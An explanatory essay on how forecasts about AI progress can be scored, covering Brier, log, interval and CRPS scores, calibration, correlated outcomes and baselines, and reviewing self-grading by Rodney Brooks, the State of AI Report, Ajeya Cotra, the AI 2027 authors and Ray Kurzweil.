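Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 65% chance, another gives it 20%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.65² = 0.4225 and 0.20² = 0.04. They gave 35% and 80% to the actual outcome, so the second forecaster's log score is better by log₂(0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. If the event had happened, the first forecaster's log score would have been better by log₂(0.65 / 0.20), or about 1.7 bits.

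The 65% comes from Greenblatt's reading of Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance within six. He claimed "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei on that basis. Greenblatt hadn't published a probability of his own, so the 20% is only an illustration. An earlier forecast of 30% would have earned him exactly one bit. Even a forecast of 0% would have earned only about 1.5 bits, because on this reading Amodei had left a 35% chance of being wrong. The score also depends on whether the grader decides the prediction came true. A grader who counts every useful script at Anthropic might decide that it did, and the credit would then go to Amodei.

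A gap in log scores can also be read as evidence for one forecasting method over another. Gneiting and Raftery trace this reading to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the gap the "weight of evidence." By the reasoning behind Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet, a reader who had trusted both forecasters equally should respond to a gap of 1.2 bits by putting about 70% of that trust in the one who said 20%. This shift is modest, and it assumes that one of the two forecasters has the right probabilities, which is rarely true.

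The Brier and log scores differ most on unlikely events. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems by the end of 2026. If this doesn't happen, Cotra and a hypothetical rival who said 5% would both get nearly perfect Brier scores. If it does, Cotra would score 0.99 and the rival 0.90, a small difference given that the rival thought it ten times as likely. The log score would separate them by 3.3 bits. The log score is therefore probably the better choice for forecasts about catastrophes.

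The drawback of the logarithmic score is that anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no number of later successes can repair. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, thinks this is sometimes fair, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome is bankrupt and can't bet again. Forecasters who expect to be graded this way should never say 0% or 100%.

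The Brier and log scores can also rank forecasters differently on questions with more than two answers, such as which company will have the best coding agent at the end of the year. MacKay, whose mathematics department in York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, gives the example of an imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana. One person gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins, and the first person gets a slightly better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20, despite giving the win a lower probability. This happens because the Brier score also depends on how people spread their probability over the wrong answers, and the second person put all of it on a draw. The second person gets the better log score, which depends only on the probability given to the right answer.

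### Calibration, and telling likely events from unlikely ones

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that, for example, events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone isn't very useful, because someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on three days in ten is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, which is called discrimination.

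The table below shows four imaginary forecasters who answered the same 20 questions about AI. The event asked about happened for eight of the first ten questions and two of the other ten.

| Forecaster | First ten questions | Other ten questions | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Well calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | −0.72 |
| Underconfident | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | −0.85 |
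| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | minus infinity |

The last three forecasters sorted the questions equally well and differed only in calibration. The uninformative forecaster was perfectly calibrated, because half of the events happened, but did no sorting.

MacKay gives a formula that separates these abilities. The grader first puts forecasts with the same stated probability into groups. Then

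Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all events that happened. In the table f is one half, so uncertainty is 0.25 for every forecaster. Resolution measures discrimination. It is the average squared gap between f and the share of events that happened in each group. For the last three forecasters it is 0.3², or 0.09. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that happened in each group. The underconfident forecaster said 60% where the share was 80%, and 40% where it was 20%, so reliability is 0.2² = 0.04. That forecaster's score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20.

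Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination, because a formula can adjust a forecaster's probabilities but can't improve their judgement of which events are likelier. Brier reported on 85 rain forecasts in which it rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones fairly well but exaggerated the chance of rain, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. AI forecasting systems tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, found that language models often give a probability like 60% when 85% would be right. A formula that pushes every answer away from 50% improved their scores.

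Measuring calibration takes more forecasts than most people who write about AI have made. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 80% confidence will get exactly eight right only 30% of the time, and six or fewer right 12% of the time.

### Scoring a range or a whole distribution

For a quantity such as METR's time horizon, a grader could check whether the true value fell inside the forecaster's range. This would reward anyone who gave a range from zero to a million hours. The interval score adds a charge for width:

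Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value falls outside)

The lower and upper ends of the range are l and u, and α is the probability left outside it. A lower score is better. Cotra's range for the end of 2026 ran from her 20th percentile, 15 hours, to her 80th, about 40 hours, so α is 0.4 and each hour by which the outcome falls outside the range adds five points to the score. The table compares her range with two other 60% ranges, both invented.

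| Outcome | Cotra, 15 to 40 hours | Narrow, 20 to 30 hours | Wide, 10 to 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| 24 hours | 25 | 10 | 90 |
| 60 hours | 125 | 160 | 90 |

The penalty for a miss gives forecasters a reason to report the range they actually believe. Lowering the upper end by an hour always reduces the penalty by one point, but adds five points if the true value lies above the upper end. These effects balance when the chance of a value above the upper end is one in five, so forecasters expect the best score when they set the upper end at their 80th percentile.

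A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows why a grader should check more than how often the ranges contain the true value. They compared three methods of producing 95% ranges for an artificial series of numbers, with 100,000 forecasts from each. The ranges from all three methods contained the true value about 95% of the time. But the method with the narrowest ranges on average had a worse interval score than the method based on the true probabilities, 10.64 against 9.55 (lower is better). Its average was narrow because its range shrank to a single point exactly when the series was hardest to predict.

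When a quantity grows by doubling, the choice of units affects the score. Outcomes of 10 and 60 hours both miss Cotra's range by a factor of 1.5, but measured in hours, the low outcome scores 50 and the high one scores 125. Measured in doublings, both score about 4.3. Forecasters have an incentive to be honest with either unit, but the grader should choose one before seeing the result. There may also be no exact result to score. Cotra expected that a horizon at her 80th percentile would be too long for METR to measure accurately, and her 40 hours was a guess at the real value.

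Some forecasters give a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to this case. A distribution implies a probability that the value will be at most 10 hours, at most 11 hours, and so on for every other threshold. The CRPS takes the squared error at each threshold and adds them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the stated probability that the value will be at most y, x is the true value, and 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise.

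Suppose a forecaster gives a one-third chance each to 15, 24 and 40 hours. If the answer is 24, the CRPS is 2.8 hours, and if it is 60, the CRPS is 28.1 hours. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error, so a forecast of 24 hours would score 0 in the first case and 36 in the second. This makes the CRPS useful for comparing people who published a distribution with people who published only one number.

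### How little a few forecasts prove

Cotra also listed five things she thought AI couldn't do in January 2026 but probably could by the end of the year. They include organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. She gave each about an 80% chance and expected to get four of the five right. The deadline is 31 December, so the full list is unresolved as of late November.

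If the five forecasts are independent and her 80% is correct, the chance that four or more come true is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74

If each prediction really has only a 60% chance of coming true, she is substantially overconfident, but four or more will still come true with probability 0.34. Getting four or more right is therefore only about twice as likely if she is well calibrated as if she is overconfident. Getting three or fewer right wouldn't prove much either, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that about a quarter of the time.

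Telling the two cases apart takes about 50 independent forecasts. A grader who requires at least 36 hits out of 50 will wrongly fail the well-calibrated forecaster about 6% of the time and wrongly pass the overconfident one about 5% of the time. Few people have published 50 resolved forecasts about AI at any probability, let alone 50 at 80%.

Luck matters even more at the top of a leaderboard, because the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. Cotra entered a survey for 2025, run by a group called Sage, that had 413 entrants and only 11 questions. MacKay won the first of his department's tournaments in 2010 with rough estimates, then did much worse once his colleagues started using data on the teams.

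A prize for first place also spoils the incentive to be honest, even if the score itself is strictly proper. Someone in third place with a few matches left has the best chance of winning by making extreme forecasts. MacKay, who was leading, gave more cautious probabilities than he believed, to protect his lead. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department, in second place, had been copying all along. Collecting every forecast before the first match prevents people from adjusting their forecasts to their position in the table.

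### When one model settles many questions

These calculations assume that outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of forecasts about AI. Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024. About a week later, OpenAI's announcement of o3 changed the outlook for two of the survey's five benchmark questions. OpenAI claimed 72% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was about 2%.

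Statisticians have a rough formula for how much information is lost. If each pair among n outcomes has correlation r, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Nobody knows the correct correlation for AI forecasts. It is presumably high between two coding benchmarks and lower between a coding benchmark and an opinion poll.

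In the extreme case, Cotra's five forecasts would either all come true or all fail. She would then get all five right with probability 0.8 if she is well calibrated and 0.6 if the true chance is 60%, so a perfect result would hardly favor either view. Her tasks are less closely linked than that, since a model can improve at mathematics without getting better at making videos, but faster AI progress overall would help with all of them.

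Cotra made a second list of five tasks that she was about 80% confident AI still wouldn't be able to do. Unexpectedly fast progress would tend to make her first list right and the second wrong, and slow progress would do the reverse. It is better to grade the lists separately, because in a combined count the hits on one would partly offset the misses on the other. She could get a respectable seven out of ten even if she had considerably misjudged the speed of AI progress.

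Large datasets can have the same weakness. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, but these came from only 322 markets, each asked about on five dates, so every five questions shared one outcome. The sample size of a forecasting record should probably be the number of separate developments that decided the results.

### Baselines

A score means little unless you know what a forecaster with no skill could have scored. For recurring events, the usual baseline is the historical frequency. In Brier's first example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, but nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times. If the historical frequency had been 20%, a forecaster who used it every time would have scored 0.44.

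A skill score expresses the improvement as a fraction:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

Brier's forecasts had a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and a negative figure means the forecaster would have done better to copy the baseline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier score the gain from gaming them becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

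Some events, such as an AI organising a birthday party, have no historical frequency to use as a baseline. For measured quantities, the natural baseline is that the past trend continues, but someone has to choose which trend. The three growth rates in METR's January figures lead to time horizons of about 19, 37 or 91 hours after a year. If the true figure turned out to be 60 hours, Cotra's median of 24 would be closer than the slowest trend but further off than the other two. A grader could make her look skilled or unskilled by choosing the baseline afterwards, so forecasters should name one when they publish.

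Where a prediction market exists, its price is a much harder baseline to beat than always forecasting 50%. Alur and colleagues describe an earlier AI forecaster that had led ForecastBench overall. On questions taken from prediction markets, it scored 0.109, far better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But its instructions included the market prices, and repeating those prices would have earned a better score of 0.096.

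### Different questions, different scores

Some sets of questions are much easier than others. The same Bridgewater system had Brier scores ranging from 0.075 to 0.126 across four sets. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who says "10%" every day will score 0.09 without knowing which days are more likely to be wet. That is better than the 0.16 scored by the well-calibrated forecaster in the table of 20 questions, who had real skill. Skill scores reduce this problem, but MacKay points out that dividing by the baseline also changes how heavily each error counts. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different frequencies.

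*An IRT forecasting model* describes how a person's average Brier score can rise or fall with the events they choose to forecast. Forecasters who choose their own questions can therefore improve their scores by adding easy ones. Someone with ten serious forecasts about AI and an average of 0.25 could add ten events that almost certainly won't happen and give each a 1% chance. If none of them happened, the average would fall to about 0.125.

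Skipping questions has a similar effect. If one person answers all 20 questions in a survey and another answers only the 12 that seem easy, the grader should compare them on those 12. The grader can also fill each gap with the baseline forecast, so that skipping a question neither helps nor hurts relative to the baseline. The forecasts should also have been made at about the same time, since a forecast for December is much easier to make in November than in January.

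ForecastBench shows how hard it is to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Its human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and newer AI systems have answered different ones. The organisers adjust the scores for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the result is still partly an extrapolation. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions about standard data series such as share prices. By April, after more questions had resolved, three of the four had fallen below it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in superforecasters outranking AI systems, but its objection applies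 whichever group is ahead.

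## How forecasters have graded themselves

Most people who forecast AI never appear on a leaderboard like ForecastBench, so the main evidence of their accuracy is the grades they publish for themselves. These grades are hard to compare because one forecaster colour-codes dates, another counts correct predictions, and a third estimates the speed of progress.

### Rodney Brooks's earliest dates

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Most of the predictions give an earliest year, marked "NET" ("no earlier than"). Some give a latest year, marked "BY", and a few are marked "NIML" ("not in my lifetime"), meaning not before 2050. As the years pass, Brooks colours each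 date to mark it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the eighth review of his own predictions, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up "pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. He found this ironic because he thinks many readers in 2018 considered them very pessimistic.

One of his successes depends on a generous reading. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. But language models are a form of deep learning, as his own description of how they work shows, so a strict grader could mark the prediction as still open.

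Brooks also discusses two things that his tables leave out. The total number of flights by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew from 46 in 2018 to 582 by January 2026. He hadn't foreseen anything like that growth, but it didn't count against him because he had made no specific prediction about the Falcon 9. He had also nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but sensibly decided that he knew too little about it, which also kept a likely miss off his record.

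The main weakness of Brooks's method is that an earliest date is hard to get wrong. He wrote that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. He now thinks it is "much, much further away" but still marks the date as accurate. He also calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. Only one of the 18 entries in his table on cars also has a latest date. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2028" beside every technology that seemed difficult would also have scored well.

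Brooks risked being wrong when he gave a latest date. He predicted that by 2026 private companies would be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week. Both companies in the business have paused their flights, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic. He also thinks his prediction that a major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031 is in "grave danger".

In August 2026, Brooks replaced his long tables with shorter ones. He explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that the remaining dates were sparse and that technology had often gone in directions nobody expected. He had announced the change in January, so he wasn't reacting to a sudden run of misses. The shorter tables keep every prediction and its original date but drop the columns of comments, so readers have to find the older posts to learn why he graded an early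 date as he did.

He also settled seven predictions before their dates had fully passed, leaving 19 open. Some of these early verdicts are very safe. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of American car sales in 2025, so they won't reach 30% in 2026. Others amount to new forecasts. Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and he doesn't see how it could then grow fivefold in a year. He is probably right, but he could have left the prediction open until January 2028.

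Definitions matter more here than early grading. In 2018 Brooks meant cars that drive without any human help, and Waymo's staff can still advise its cars remotely. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count Waymo's service as driverless, which made the prediction easier to refute, but it still held. He also predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would arrive in a major American city no earlier than 2032. Under the relaxed definition, most passengers would probably say that Waymo already runs one, which would make Brooks wrong by several years. He treats that prediction as still open, a grade that depends entirely on his stricter definition. That definition is defensible because it is what he meant at the time.

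Brooks's five new predictions, which run to the end of 2035, will be harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". Brooks adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic. A predicted success rate for each of ten household tasks would be easier to grade.

### The State of AI Report's hits and partial hits

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research and business, ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the authors go back over the list, mark every prediction "hit", "partial" or "miss", and briefly explain why. Their stated policy is never to edit the original wording or quietly change a verdict.

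By the 2026 edition they had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The score is 48% (33/69) if only full hits count, and 57% (39.5/69) if each partial counts as half a hit. The choice matters most for the latest year, because they graded half of the 2025 predictions as partials. Between the 2024 and 2025 predictions, the score with half credit fell from 60% to 45%, a fairly ordinary drop, while full hits fell from five out of ten to two out of ten.

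A "partial" verdict is supposed to mean that the prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold that was "approached but not crossed". The table compares that rule with five verdicts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

| Prediction, with the year it was made | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A small image-recognition model matches the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters (2021) | A model "almost matched" it, with 89.53% and about a fifth of the parameters | Hit |
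| Agents built on transformers, the design behind language models, surpass people in large and rich games (2021) | Two systems "make progress in this direction" | Hit |
| A large AI company acquires or builds a company making chips for running AI models (2023) | OpenAI's head was reportedly raising huge sums, and cloud companies were building their own chips | Hit |
| An AI-generated song reaches the American top ten or Spotify's list of top hits for 2024 (2023) | One song "already did this", and another reached number 27 in Germany | Hit |
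| Someone investigates an AI media company for misuse during the 2024 American election (2023) | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Partial |

By the authors' own definition, the first four look like partials at best and the fifth is a miss. Regrading them lowers the strict score from 48% to 42% and the score with half credit from 57% to 54%. The authors also graded themselves too harshly at least once. They predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with a company working on general AI, and they marked this as partial because Nvidia invested in several such companies instead of one. Stricter grading therefore changes the overall result little, and readers can regrade the predictions themselves because every verdict comes with its reason.

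The rule against editing has at least one exception. According to a note beside the prediction about chip companies, the 2024 edition "broadened" the wording to "acquires or builds". The authors also graded one prediction too early. They forecast that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026, and marked this as partial before the November vote.

The larger problem is that the predictions don't include probabilities. The authors say that most of them concern unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong benchmark. That is reasonable, since getting 48% right would be outstanding if each event had a 10% chance and poor if each had an 80% chance. But nobody recorded those chances, and some of the correct predictions were close to saying that nothing much would change. In 2019 the authors predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that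 year, and Waymo, the leader, drove 1.45 million. They also correctly predicted that Nvidia's challengers would fail to weaken its position and that countries would make only limited progress on governing AI.

In their predictions up to 2024, the authors scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, counting half credit. Geopolitics and investment had four predictions each, so changing one verdict from miss to hit would raise that topic's score by 25 points. The authors say their misses were more about timing than direction. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this as a miss the following year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

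Nine predictions are open for 2027. Some are precise, such as the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It gives no threshold, so whoever grades it will have to decide what counts as artificial general intelligence.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Cotra entered her 2025 forecasts in the survey run by Sage, whose staff resolved the questions and published the outcomes. In January 2026 she compared her answers with those outcomes. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. She had forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times twelve) would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion. Sage put the result at $30.5 billion.

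Cotra overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated practical value, the opposite of the mistakes people usually assume forecasters make. She felt she had made the usual mistakes in earlier years, but said she couldn't be sure because she hadn't registered clear predictions then.

When she looked for the cause of her error, she first suspected that she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied Sage's figure for 2024 by the growth she expected. A friend who had looked into it thought the 2024 figure should have been about $6.4 billion. The same growth would then have given about $24 billion, so if the friend was right, roughly half of her error came from the data she was given.

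Her next revenue forecast, for December 2026, had a median of $110 billion, a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A grader should use the dollar figure, since she asked to be judged on it.

In August 2026 Cotra scored ten of her forecasts for the year, about five months early. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she did this "with a lot of help from and delegation to" the AI models Fable and Sol. The forecasts concern what AI can do, so the models helped judge systems like themselves. A person should check the scores again after 31 December.

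### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

*AI 2027* described a sequence of events, so it could be graded on how quickly the world was moving through them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matches the predicted speed, and 0.5 means that the world takes two years to cover what the scenario covers in one. Their overall estimate for the period to the end of 2025 was about 0.65.

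In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, these intervals become 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and 32/0.65 ≈ 49 months, which gives December 2027 and May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported the same range, late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

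Lifland and Kokotajlo used 15 quantitative predictions. Seven of these concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so a simple average of all 15 gives a high multiplier. They averaged within each category and then averaged the category results, so that computing power counted only once. They argued that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing, which other measures track directly. The dates in this table come from dividing 21 and 32 months by each multiplier, before any adjustment for a slowdown.

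| Way of averaging | Multiplier | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 0.58 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| Overall estimate | 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the first milestone by almost a year. Averaging by category seems the better choice, though it is less flattering because it makes the scenario look further off. The computing figures are shaky because companies keep the size of their training runs secret. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they called their own uncertainty extremely wide.

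The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Entrants in the AI Digest survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, which happened in October. Cotra had likewise overestimated a benchmark score and underestimated sales.

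#### The wrongly drawn curve

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. The graph released with the scenario showed how the 80% time horizon would grow, but its curve contained an error. Progress by the end of 2025 was 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve and 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the underlying model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures and added that their newer model would have given a figure between them.

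Readers in April 2025 could rely only on the published graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast they received. The 1.04 figure is more relevant to whether the model's method works, but it involves some selection, because the path came from the subset of the model's runs in which AI surpasses human coders in March 2027, as in the scenario. A match with one of the faster runs doesn't show that the model's range of dates was right.

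#### Speed-up, where both sides are guesses

The lowest grade was for AI's speed-up of AI research, which had progressed at 17% of the predicted pace. A critic called this the most important part of the forecast and at first took the figure to mean that the speed-up itself was 17% of the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the low grade came mostly from a revised starting point.

To use invented numbers, suppose the scenario predicted that the speed-up would rise from 1.3 to 1.6 during 2025, and its writers later decided that it had risen from 1.1 to 1.4. The rise of 0.3 would match the prediction. But if they compared the new figure of 1.4 with the old starting point of 1.3, they would find a rise of only 0.1, a third of what they predicted.

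So the 17% probably makes the trend look worse than it was. The writers were still wrong about how useful AI was when they published, and that error matters to anyone who planned around their dates. Also, nobody measures this speed-up directly. The same people estimated the starting point, the forecast and the outcome, so the figure isn't an independent check.

#### The events in the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. They acknowledged that one of these, a description of how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario was published. They also admitted that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas the scenario had put its fictional leader three to nine months ahead.

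Other verdicts depend more on judgement. The scenario had people instructing coding agents through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. That use was not especially common, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* treated the "spirit" of the prediction as correct because people were using agents more autonomously. It also rated AI's ability to help with biological weapons as on track, since OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. One reader objected that the companies had described those changes as precautions, which is much weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability. A commenter on the forum version added that nobody can check a claim such as "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

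#### The revised estimate and what critics made of it

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue had overtaken the predicted path in the meantime. But the group had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 computing figures from its list of predictions. The bad miss on SWE-bench therefore no longer counted, and the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The group also recorded some new misses. Its biggest error was on how prominent AI would be in opinion polls, and as far as it could tell, the merger of China's AI projects that the scenario predicted for mid-2026 hadn't happened.

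Several more of the scenario's predictions are for the end of 2026 and remain unresolved as of late November. They include annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, software work in AI research going 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, and an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks.

Some critics consider the whole exercise irrelevant. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the AI 2027 writers' later dates as an admission that general AI isn't coming in 2027, and said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier again. The writers had also stated in a footnote to the scenario, when they published it, that their median dates were somewhat later than 2027. One of them, commenting on Lunt's predictions, described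 the scenario as "roughly my 80th percentile aggressiveness prediction at the time".

This makes the 65% harder to interpret. If a writer thought there was only about a one-in-five chance of progress that fast, he expected slower progress, so seeing it doesn't count against his forecast. The pace multiplier compares actual progress with the story, which many readers took as a forecast, rather than with the probabilities its writers held.

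Another reader raised what is probably the most serious objection. *AI 2027* describes fairly steady progress until early 2027, then an abrupt acceleration once AI automates research. Being roughly right about the steady part is weak evidence about the acceleration, because people who don't expect an acceleration could have made much the same predictions for 2025. Lifland thinks careful work can find evidence beforehand about whether the acceleration will happen. But he and Kokotajlo also expected that, by the end of 2026, it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether it will begin in 2027.

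### "What 2026 Looks Like"

*AI 2027* attracted so much attention partly because Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario that turned out largely right. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI's progress from 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", then conceded some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. Alexander had co-written the new scenario with Kokotajlo, so he had a reason to be generous.

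*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a forum user, graded the story more systematically and produced a lower figure. It turned the part covering 2022 to 2024 into 35 separate predictions.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of the predictions were fully correct, and the share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The published totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, reflect an addition error.

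To help separate foresight from safe statements, the grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). One of the most impressive predictions was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. A commenter pointed to a model trained that year with about 3 × 10^25. Two of the worst predictions were that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024 and that "lots of new fabs", or chip factories, would ease the chip shortage. The grader found that seven fabs had opened since 2022 and only three of them seemed able to make chips relevant to AI.

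This outside grading has weaknesses too. The grader spent about an hour on it, or less than two minutes per prediction, and relied mostly on intuition. The grader then showed the results to Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, and changed several marks after his comments. Kokotajlo had offered a single plausible story, not a list of claims, so the grader also had to decide which sentences counted as predictions, and a second grader might have counted 20 or 50.

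The grader also had an AI model, o3-mini, grade the predictions. Its marks for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average. The model had no web search, and it graded a prediction for 2030 even though that year had not yet arrived.

### Ray Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers' marks

The best-known book graded by both its author and outsiders is *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009. In 2010 he graded 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later recruited volunteers from the forum LessWrong to grade the book's predictions for 2009. They judged no more than about half to be true or mostly true.

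The gap is probably too large to come from a few careless marks. Many of the predictions described technologies as common or routine, and a grader can mark such a prediction correct because the product exists or wrong because few people use it. Kurzweil had an incentive to choose the first reading. Nobody recorded in 1999 how likely each event seemed, so even the volunteers' lower figure may be a good result for predictions made a decade ahead.

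Regrading the State of AI Report's doubtful verdicts changed its score by only a few points, whereas Kurzweil's self-assessment was inflated by 30 or 40. The report's forecasts had one-year deadlines and often a stated threshold. Self-grading probably inflates scores most when a forecast is loosely worded and only the forecaster can say what it meant.

### Signs of a trustworthy self-assessment

Readers rarely have time to regrade a whole list, but they can quickly check the few verdicts that help the forecaster most. For each one, they can see whether the stated evidence satisfies the prediction as originally worded. If the forecaster doesn't provide the original wording or the evidence, the overall percentage deserves little weight.

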